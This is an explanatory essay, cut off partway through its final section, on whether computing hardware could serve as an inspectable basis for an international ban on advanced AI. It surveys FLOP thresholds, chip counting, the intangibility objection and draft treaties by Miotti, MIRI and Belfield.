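# Computing power as a physical basis for banning advanced AI

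## How AI models are made, and what weapons bans count

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the hardware that supplies it. It is the most physical input to AI, since the chips fill buildings and use a great deal of electricity. People who want governments to ban the most advanced AI have therefore looked to compute as something inspectors could check, much as they already check uranium and certain chemicals. Whether that could work depends partly on how developers make AI models and partly on how weapons bans operate, which is less directly than the word "ban" suggests.

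### From data and chips to weights

Nearly all of today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. Meta's language model Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights.

Computers set a model's weights automatically in a training run. They pass examples through the network, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Language models are trained mostly to predict the next word of a text. After a very large number of repetitions, the developer has the finished weights as a file of numbers, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

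Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to this process. Algorithms here means the source code that defines the network's structure and how its weights are adjusted. Skilled people have to combine the three inputs. Many people can hold the same dataset, program or finished weights without making anyone's copy worse. Compute is different because a chip has a fixed capacity, and the capacity one user occupies is unavailable to everyone else.

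The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training as the stage of training that takes the most data and compute. It lasts weeks or months, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model, either with further examples from a particular field or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage has traditionally needed much less compute. According to the report, earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pre-training, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

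Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. Running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it did, "perhaps only a few dozen chips" according to a 2024 estimate by Sastry and colleagues. Serving millions of users takes much more, and they estimate that most of the world's AI compute goes to inference. Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021 to inference. Reasoning systems add to the demand because they generate long intermediate workings before they answer.

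Developers accept these costs because more compute has reliably produced better models. Researchers have found that as compute, data and model size grow together, error on the training task falls along a smooth curve, a pattern described by scaling laws. Gains in any particular skill are much less predictable. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, estimates that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Better chips account for only part of that growth, since the computation a dollar buys doubled roughly every two to two and a half years over the same period. Developers achieved the rest by spending more and wiring more chips together.

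### FLOP, AI chips and H100-equivalents

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it took. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers like 3.7. Chip makers quote a chip's speed in FLOP per second, which relates to FLOP as litres per minute does to litres.

The totals are easier to understand as ratios. Suppose a cluster of chips performs 10^22 FLOP in one hour. It would need 100 hours, a little over four days, for a run of 10^24 FLOP, and 10,000 hours, almost fourteen months, for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A developer who wants to finish the 10^26 run within a few months needs a much bigger cluster.

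Real models help to fix the scale:

- AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP, according to Heim and colleagues. It is a specialised model with one job.
- DeepSeek-V2, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 10^24 FLOP. This figure and the next two come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.
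- GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25, or a fifth of a 10^26 run.
- Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 4.6 × 10^26.

Most of these numbers are outsiders' estimates, since developers seldom publish the real ones. Epoch AI estimated the GPT-4 figure from the hardware and the length of the training run, and rates it as low-precision. It is more confident in the Grok-3 figure. When it has only a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small next to the hundredfold steps between 10^22, 10^24 and 10^26.

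Lawmakers already use FLOP to set compute thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP, or a number of chips, above which a rule applies. Epoch AI cites the European Union's AI Act, which places models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in its category of "systemic risk". In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. His successor revoked the order in January 2025. Neither threshold triggers a ban. Both use FLOP as a stand-in for capability, which is harder to measure and can't be known for certain before training ends.

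An AI chip is a processor built for AI that does thousands of calculations at once, while an ordinary computer's main processor does only a few. This design suits neural networks because training them consists largely of the same simple operations on enormous tables of numbers. The best-known examples are Nvidia's H100 and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first designed to draw images on screens. Sastry and colleagues use the term "AI chips" only for high-end data center hardware, not for the graphics cards in gaming computers.

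Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is a convenient unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The measure is rough because it relies on specifications on paper, while a chip's real performance also depends on its memory and on how fast it exchanges data with its neighbours. The world's cumulative stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by the time Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

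### The finished weapon and its precursors

Governments can ban a finished weapon, such as a nuclear warhead or a shell full of nerve agent. They can also control its precursors, the materials and items that anyone making the weapon would need. Bans that work usually do both, and inspectors spend much of their effort on the precursors.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons to include toxic chemicals "and their precursors", along with the munitions that would release them and the equipment for firing those munitions. The definition exempts chemicals intended for permitted purposes, as long as their types and quantities fit those purposes. The same chemical may therefore be lawful stock in one factory and part of a weapon in another, depending on its purpose. Inspectors judge that purpose largely by whether the type and amount make sense for the permitted use.

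The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex sorts the chemicals of most concern into lists called schedules, with the most dangerous in Schedule 1. Under the guidelines reproduced in OPCW (2019), the grounds for putting a chemical in Schedule 1 include that somebody has already developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a chemical weapon, or that its structure closely resembles that of a listed agent. The guidelines cover both toxic chemicals and their precursors, so a "scheduled chemical" may be a poison or an ingredient of one. *Information About the Convention*, a summary from National Authority CWC, the Indian body responsible for the treaty, explains that governments must declare what they hold, starting within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force for them.

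Nuclear controls rely even more heavily on the precursor. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants raise the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Low-enriched uranium fuels power stations, while highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb. Plutonium offers another route to a bomb and is subject to similar controls. Sastry and colleagues describe much of the international regime as a kind of accounting, in which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can check records of who produces nuclear material, where it goes, and how it is used and disposed of. Enrichment capacity gets special attention because it determines "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

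Nuclear inspections focus on enriched uranium rather than warheads. A warhead is small enough to hide, and its owner will not let inspectors examine it closely, because they would learn how it works. Engineers have had to develop "information barriers" that let inspectors confirm a few facts about a warhead and learn nothing else. Enriched uranium comes out of large, expensive plants, in quantities that people can weigh. Checking it also gives earlier warning, since a state caught enriching too much does not yet have a weapon. The material is scarcer than knowledge of weapon design, which has leaked and spread for decades. Sastry and colleagues cite historical studies in which states that had such knowledge often still failed to build a bomb.

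The drawback of this approach is that precursors also have legitimate uses. Power stations need uranium and industry needs chemicals, so a complete ban on precursors is rarely practical. Governments must decide how much to allow, for whom and for what purpose, and keep checking for as long as the weapons ban lasts.

For AI, the equivalent of the finished weapon would be a trained model's weights, and the equivalent of the precursor would be AI chips. The analogy is a little loose, because training does not use up chips the way a chemical reaction uses up its ingredients. Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data center to an enrichment plant.

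### The objection, the reply and three claims

The intangibility objection is the claim that nobody can effectively ban AI because it has no physical object to inspect, count or remove. A trained model is a file, and the methods for making one are in published papers and researchers' heads, so both can easily cross borders. Chemical and nuclear weapons inspectors, by contrast, have stocks they can weigh, seal and destroy.

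Supporters of a ban based on computing power accept that model weights are intangible, so they would ban the training that produces them. The most capable models are trained on thousands of specialised chips in large, power-hungry data centers. Inspectors can find those buildings and count the chips, and governments can withhold chips from anyone who breaks the rules.

The reply depends on three claims:

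1. Dangerous AI needs many chips. This is a claim about a minimum. That today's leading developers use enormous clusters is not quite enough; it must also be true that nobody could reach the capabilities the ban is aimed at with a small one.
2. Outsiders can verify the chips and their use. Verification, in general terms, is one party's ability to check that another keeps an agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the UN, includes both the number of chips in use and what their owners do with them among the things a verifier might check. Unless a ban forbids large clusters altogether, inspectors need both, since the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions with a permitted one.
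3. Both stay true for long enough. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields, has been rising, and researchers are working on distributed training, in which one training run is spread over several separate sites. How long is "long enough" depends on what the ban is for. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may affect when a capability becomes widely available more than whether it does, and a ban meant to buy ten years needs much less from this claim than one meant to be permanent.

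## The case that AI is too intangible to ban

Written out in full, the intangibility objection is a short argument:

1. A government can enforce a ban only if inspectors have something to locate, count and remove.
2. AI capability lies in code, data, know-how and weights, and inspectors can't locate, count or remove any of those.
3. So no government can enforce a ban on AI.

The argument is valid, but Premise 1 is too strong as a general rule. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the defence analysts Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre, describes arms agreements that have worked without formal inspections. The treaties against cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines only require governments to be open about getting rid of their stocks. Under the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence services to monitor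 each other. Lamberth and Scharre think states mostly keep such agreements because they fear that a rival will respond to a violation with one of its own.

Still, something close to premise 1 probably holds for advanced AI. Lamberth and Scharre note that states have turned to formal inspections particularly for weapons that a government could develop in secret, such as nuclear and chemical ones. They also find that arms control succeeds most often when the weapon isn't especially valuable, which they say explains why most of the world has renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their warheads. People who want to ban advanced AI think it would be enormously powerful, which would make it tempting to build, and a developer could train it in secret. A ban would therefore need a way to check compliance, even if inspectors never removed anything.

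Premise 2 has a more obvious gap, since it leaves out compute. Some people who call AI uncontrollable mean that inspectors would have nothing to look at, and the existence of chips is enough to refute that. Others mean that the ingredients of AI are too widespread for anyone to control, or that permitted and forbidden AI run on the same machines. With them, the dispute is over how much the existence of chips would help to enforce a ban.

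### Nothing to inspect

Software is the best evidence for this version of the argument. Lamberth and Scharre, who write about military AI, point out that a "smart" weapon may look much like a "dumb" one of the same kind. An observer might see the sensors on a vehicle but not the program that interprets their data. Inspectors could ask to examine the program, but a government would hesitate to show its weapons' code to a rival, who might find weaknesses in it. Even a government that agreed could change the program after the inspectors left, far faster than it could build another missile or enrichment plant. Lamberth and Scharre think intrusive inspections will remain a weak option until somebody solves this problem. They discuss a device that would report every change to a weapon's software, but it would need further technical work and permanent access to the weapon. A routine update just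 before a war could also convince the other side that its rival had broken the treaty.

The United States government has already tried to control one kind of software, encryption, because it feared that criminals would use it to communicate out of reach of the police. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, recount the episode in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The government imposed export controls, proposed compulsory "backdoors" for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the source code of one encryption algorithm on a T-shirt. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan tell the story as a warning about government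 power, but it is also a good precedent for the claim that software is hard to control.

The comparison with encryption fails because encryption runs on an ordinary computer, while training a leading AI model takes a building full of specialised chips, however easy the code is to copy. Lamberth and Scharre accept that AI depends on hardware. They call chips "a controllable physical resource" and argue that limits on large-scale compute would work even if some chips got past the controls, because a banned developer would need a great many chips before they were of any use.

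Computing power offers a basis for banning only AI that needs a lot of it. A program that steers a small drone doesn't need a data center to run. In such cases, Lamberth and Scharre suggest banning the visible object whatever software it carries, which would mean forbidding all small armed drones rather than only the autonomous ones. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile rather than only those with nuclear warheads.

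Lamberth and Scharre call a total ban on military AI "unworkable" and liken it to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization", but they think states could ban particular military uses if the rules were clear and each side could check on the other. They propose four ways of checking: limits on computing hardware, inspections, limits on physical features such as size and payload, and rules about how a system visibly behaves. Their objection to a total ban rests on how general AI is, how many countries will have it, and how hard it is to say what counts as "AI", and has little to do with intangibility. A ban on training runs above a stated number of FLOP would avoid at least the problem of defining AI, and it would cover much less than a ban on all military AI.

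They also say they would have less confidence in chips if chip-making spread to many countries, if better algorithms sharply cut the compute a given capability needs, or if developers released their model weights or had them stolen. They worry that American export controls could spread chip-making, because a country that can't buy chips has more reason to learn to make them. To gain confidence in software, they would need to see an inspection method that still works after the next update.

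### Ingredients too widespread to control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the spread that worries Lamberth and Scharre is already far along. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and they argue against "nonproliferation", by which they mean any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Such policies include export controls on chips, licences for building models, and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

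People who think AI is too intangible to ban argue that the knowledge needed to build a capable model is already common, because many organisations publish their complete code, data and training methods. Training is expensive, but the price is insignificant for a government or a rich company. Stopping every actor who could afford it would take more international cooperation than the world has ever managed. Meanwhile, better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the price. As more data centers become able to train these models, monitoring them becomes less practical, and people with bad intentions can ignore licensing rules.

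Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments that persist with restrictions to need "increasingly draconian measures". If the compute needed for some dangerous capability fell tenfold, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 10^25 to catch it, and inspectors would have to watch every cluster that could manage the smaller run. Another tenfold fall would bring in still more companies and universities. The chips would be as easy to count as before, but inspectors would have many more owners to visit, most of them with no interest in anything dangerous.

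Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons most directly in their 2026 essay, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think it was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is "genuinely hard to get around". They write that AI has no equivalent bottleneck.

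Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with the thousands of chips a leading model needs, and the same essay discusses export controls on chips. The essay argues that rivals, especially states, can match the leading models within months. Because anyone can also download open-weight models or pay for remote access to the leading companies' systems, it puts the gap between the best AI and publicly available AI at a few months at most. On this reading, chips are a physical bottleneck that doesn't hold for long. The essay adds that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo the defences of a government relying mainly on nonproliferation. It favours "resilience" instead, which means preparing society to withstand misuse, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biology and paying people to report software flaws.

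The argument is against keeping powerful AI in few hands, and only some of it applies to a ban on everyone. One objection is that nonproliferation concentrates the market, so that a flaw in one company's model becomes a flaw in every product built on it. That objection is much weaker against a rule that stops all developers at the same point. The gap of a few months is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how quickly rivals follow, not how few chips they need. A company that caught up in six months with ten thousand chips of its own would still have those chips for inspectors to find. It would also have caught up while the leaders were selling access to their models and many developers were publishing their methods. A ban would leave followers with fewer new models to copy.

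None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, because the trend in costs alone could support their case. It will hold up if the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls quickly, if developers can split a training run among many small sites, or if people can build what they want from weights that are already public. These are empirical questions, and the fact that chips are physical doesn't settle them.

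Narayanan and Kapoor grant that nonproliferation would be appealing, and possibly necessary, if future AI were a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. They consider the idea of superintelligence incoherent as people usually describe it, but they advise governments to stay ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. They also think it matters whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. In the 2025 essay they judged that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. By 2026 they were warning that AI might upset that balance, and they allowed that restricting access could help in the short run.

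Either change would give them a stronger reason to want controls but would not make controls easier to enforce. They don't say what would convince them that controls are enforceable, but their argument implies that they would have to see either the lag between the leading models and the public ones grow from months to years or the cost of reaching a given capability stop falling.

### The same hardware for everything

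Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that AI is not a separate thing that anyone could ban. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) describes it as an outgrowth of a worldwide "digital ecosystem" of computing devices, networks, data and software. The paper traces the underlying ideas to the 1940s and argues that every problem people now blame on AI came up earlier in the history of computing and the internet. In Mueller's view, governing AI would therefore mean governing nearly everything around it, including semiconductors and other devices, cloud providers, data, software and the internet. He thinks many proposals to govern AI are infeasible or would require a concentration of power that could backfire on their proponents.

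In the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), Mueller's research group applied this reasoning to a proposed halt. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had written in June 2026 that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. The group replied with a passage from one of its earlier articles, which concluded that a pause that worked would require "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide". (ICT stands for information and communications technology.)

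Mueller includes chips among the things a regulator would have to control, so his objection doesn't depend on AI being intangible. He sees controlling chips as a problem because the same chips have so many other uses. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point in *At a glance*, an annotated list of their essays, where they compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

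History supports Mueller less than one might expect. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states regulated particular products of general-purpose industry, including submarines, aircraft and poison gas, without trying to ban the combustion engine or chemistry. Some of those rules collapsed in wartime, but not because the products were hard to identify. A ban aimed at the largest training runs could likewise leave phones, laptops and gaming computers alone, because those runs use high-end data center chips. Such a ban would cover far less than the "nearly all manifestations of computing" that Mueller says a regulator must keep in view.

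However, a training run can look from the outside like other heavy computing, whereas a submarine doesn't look like a cargo ship. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 hardware-based ways of monitoring or limiting compute and judged how close each is to working. Electricity use can reveal that a large cluster exists, but it can't by itself show whether the cluster is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise a false alarm. The tools that a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chips that count their operations, are also the least developed. Until somebody builds them and shows that they work against an owner who is trying to cheat, Mueller can reasonably say that checking for forbidden training also means looking into a good deal of lawful computing.

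The Internet Governance Project also makes an argument that would hold even if inspections worked perfectly. It doubts that the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union would trust one another enough to stop, or would let foreigners examine their advanced hardware and software. It adds that if a powerful government were caught cheating, the others would have no way to make it comply. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he thinks it can be built safely. Someone could accept everything that supporters of a ban say about chips and still agree with Amodei or the Internet Governance Project.

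Mueller would have less reason to worry about surveillance if inspectors had a tool that could recognise forbidden training and disregard everything else running on the same chips. Such a tool would do little to reduce the distrust between governments. The Internet Governance Project grants that research on verification might help, but its experience promoting a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks convinced it that the hard part is getting rival states to commit. It would probably change its mind about that only if a rival state opened its data centers to foreign inspectors.

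## The case for banning advanced AI through its chips

People who want to ban advanced AI usually rely on the argument that governments could govern AI more easily through compute than through any of its other inputs. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, made this argument in 2024, though it doesn't itself call for a ban. The most capable models need a great deal of compute, which is feasible to control because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Other writers, one of them as early as 2023, have drafted treaties that would use the same properties to enforce a ban.

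### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues rate compute, the other inputs to AI and the finished model on each property:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

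The ratings are the authors' judgement rather than measurements. Compute is the only column rated "high" in every row. Trained models also score "high" on concentration, and the authors count only tens of organisations working at the frontier, but a secret model can still be stolen and copied.

Detectability means that outsiders can find a large cluster of AI chips, which a ban requires so that inspectors know where to go. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw an estimated 25 megawatts or more before counting cooling, storage and networking. The buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and their owners need permits and a large power connection. Detectability has limits, since an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial site.

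Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. A developer must either own chips or rent time on someone else's, and the owner can cut off a renter, if necessary by unplugging the machine. Nobody can cut off access to a published paper or dataset this way, because people can keep sharing copies after the original website removes it. Under a ban, governments can penalize a country that breaks the rules without using force, by blocking chip sales to it. The United States has blocked sales of the most capable AI chips to China since October 2022.

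Because computing power can be measured, a treaty can state its limits in numbers. Inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. From these figures they can work out whether a cluster could complete a training run of a given size. Talent is much harder to measure. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and certain fields. Sastry and colleagues add that civil liberties rightly limit how far governments can control what people think and whom they work with.

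The concentrated supply chain makes the other three properties easier to use. A handful of companies design and make nearly all high-end AI chips, so a government can record chips as they leave the factory instead of searching for them afterwards. An agreement could also begin with the few countries where those companies operate.

The four properties explain why governments could control compute, but not why they should step in before a model exists. In most industries, regulators act against harmful products and leave production alone. Sastry and colleagues think that would be inadequate for the worst risks from AI. One copy of a model runs on so little hardware that regulators would struggle to find every computer running the model, and a thief who stole the weights could ignore the law. A single use could also do disproportionate harm, for example if somebody used a model to design a pathogen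 and then shared the design. Governments would therefore have to regulate development as well, and developers most need chips in one place during training.

The paper comes no closer than this to supporting a ban. It makes its case "without prescribing specific policies", and its authors say they differ a good deal over which policies would be desirable. Their examples include compulsory reports of large training runs, an international chip registry, subsidies for beneficial projects, and rules requiring several parties to agree before a risky run can start. They advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone and to use compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance. A licensing scheme or a subsidy programme could rely on the same four properties. Supporters of a ban need the further premise that training above some amount of compute is too dangerous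 for any government to allow.

### Miotti's global compute cap

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, had adopted that premise in a draft treaty the year before. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, above which governments would prohibit both civilian and military AI systems. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments, outside audits and information security rules. Governments would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute these systems used.

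Each government would report the number and location of its large concentrations of advanced chips, and checks would have to find secret facilities as well as confirm declared ones. Governments would also prepare and regularly test emergency plans for stopping a training run before it crossed the threshold or immediately afterwards. Miotti expected better algorithms to reduce the compute that a dangerous system needs, so the parties would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. A future international agency could lift the threshold after finding compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

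The prohibition covers possession and use as well as development. Read literally, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which exceeded the limit about twentyfold and was already in public use. Chip inspections are much less effective at enforcing the ban on possession, because a model is a file. Miotti also doesn't say how many chips make a "large concentration", and he leaves most of the verification to the agency that governments would negotiate later. His draft sets out the form of a compute-based ban, with a prohibited zone above a regulated one, but a government would have to settle many details before enforcing it.

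### The MIRI agreement: limits on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, supplied many of those details in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for halting progress towards superintelligence until people learn how to build it safely, which could take decades. They believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and that a misaligned superintelligence could plausibly kill everyone. They think even a 10% chance of that would justify a halt. A reader who puts the chance far lower would have less reason to accept the drawbacks they admit, which include lost benefits from better AI, expense for industry, giving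 up the American lead and new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its initial Executive Council, where each would hold a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and maintain the records. The rules for new models depend on the size of the training run:

- Governments would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP.
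- A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval beforehand and would train under monitoring.
- Anyone could carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without asking.

Like the European Union's AI Act, the draft uses FLOP as a stand-in for capability. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained with less to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and because it leaves some room for algorithms to improve.

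That puts the limit below the computing power used to train several models that people already use. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so developers could not legally train either again. By the authors' count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of 2025. As a precedent for a limit below what countries already have, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of warships.

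The two examples show why the proposed limit isn't higher. Grok-3 took about 460 times as much compute as the ban would allow, and a limit just below that would restrict very few developers. But DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B came near the frontier with only four or five times the permitted amount, so a limit of 10^25 or 10^26 would leave a good deal of room for progress. The drawback of the lower limit is that many more organisations own enough chips to exceed it.

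For a run in the middle band, the developer would submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP. Two inspectors at the facility, one from the United States and one from China, would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. These checks are also meant to show the inspectors how much a given amount of compute can achieve, so that they know when to lower the thresholds. The Technical Body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medicine, even above 10^24 FLOP.

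A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Otherwise a developer could take an old model trained with 10^25 FLOP and use almost 10^24 more to improve it.

### The MIRI agreement: control of the chips

A training limit would be hard to enforce if developers could gather chips in secret, so the agreement also regulates the hardware, starting with the chips that already exist. Within 120 days, each government would have to locate every cluster above a certain size, move it into a facility declared to the Technical Body, and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the Technical Body had certified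 its destruction.

Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough, even though they will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of chips outside the system, not their share of the world's stock. They also reject voluntary registration, since China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

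The next step is to monitor new production. Inspectors would track each chip and its memory from manufacture through packaging, testing, sale and installation in a declared facility. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also limit the number of chips the world makes each year, so that no country could build up a large stock and then withdraw.

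Outside the declared facilities, nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are joined by fast connections, or work together on a task. It also limits a cluster's combined memory, to make it harder to train a forbidden model on many small sets of chips.

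The figure of 16 is derived from the training thresholds. If the chips use low-precision arithmetic and stay busy half the time, an undeclared set of 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach the monitored band at 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban line at 10^24. At the same rate, 100 H100s would cross the ban line in about four months, and 1,000 would cross it in under two weeks. A limit of a few hundred chips would have been far easier to police, but it would have allowed secret training above 10^24.

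The 16-chip limit weakens the argument that AI computing is easy to detect. Sastry and colleagues had in mind clusters of tens of thousands of chips, which use as much electricity as a town. By their figures, 16 H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, and a satellite won't find the two servers that hold them in an office basement. Scher and colleagues call the limit "likely to be challenging" to enforce, and they would rely on sales records, police work, compulsory reporting and whistleblowers to catch the smallest clusters. Those methods depend only on the fact that somebody has to make, sell, deliver and install the chips, so they don't require a cluster to be conspicuous.

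Inspectors inside the declared facilities would check that the chips were doing permitted work, such as running existing models. If the inspectors could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The agreement would also prohibit research that helps developers avoid the chip controls, as well as research that makes algorithms more efficient, because efficiency gains would make the thresholds less effective.

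### The MIRI agreement: outsiders and cheats

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that the ban must cover countries that never sign it.

The proposal's main tool is export control. Members could trade AI chips with one another fairly freely, as long as the Technical Body tracked the sales. Requests from non-members would normally be refused. Exports of chipmaking machines would be handled even more cautiously, because a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a country that joined, built its own chip industry and then left could go on producing chips for much longer. Non-members could still rent computing power from members, under monitoring. One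 attraction of joining would be the right to own chips.

If these measures failed, members could turn to diplomacy, sanctions and eventually other means of disrupting a forbidden project. Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says these means include cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. A government would need credible evidence of a violation, would have to keep its response proportionate, and should act this way only as a last resort. Military enforcement is possible because compute depends on physical hardware, which an army can destroy, unlike an algorithm. But it is unclear whether any government would bomb another's data center to enforce a limit on computing, and the risk of war is an obvious objection to the whole scheme.

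The MIRI agreement's rules for inspecting suspicious sites have a weakness that is easier to repair. As drafted, they would let the United States or China block a visit to its own territory. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours once the Executive Council had approved a visit, but the council decides by consensus and its initial members are those two countries. The article on inspections makes no exception for a member whose own site is under suspicion. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run independent verification with their own intelligence services. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version uses the same training thresholds but has a fifteen-member council that could approve an inspection by a majority. That would remove the veto, but the United States and China might be less willing to join a body that could outvote them.

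### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, who co-wrote the 2024 argument about the four properties, draws a milder conclusion from it. His *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). NPT members may not export nuclear material to a country unless it accepts safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Similarly, members of the Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless a new International AI Agency had found that it complied with AI safeguards. A country that later complied could start buying again.

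Belfield would build the agreement in four phases, starting from the export controls that the United States and its allies already have:

1. Governments would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record who owns it. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin with.
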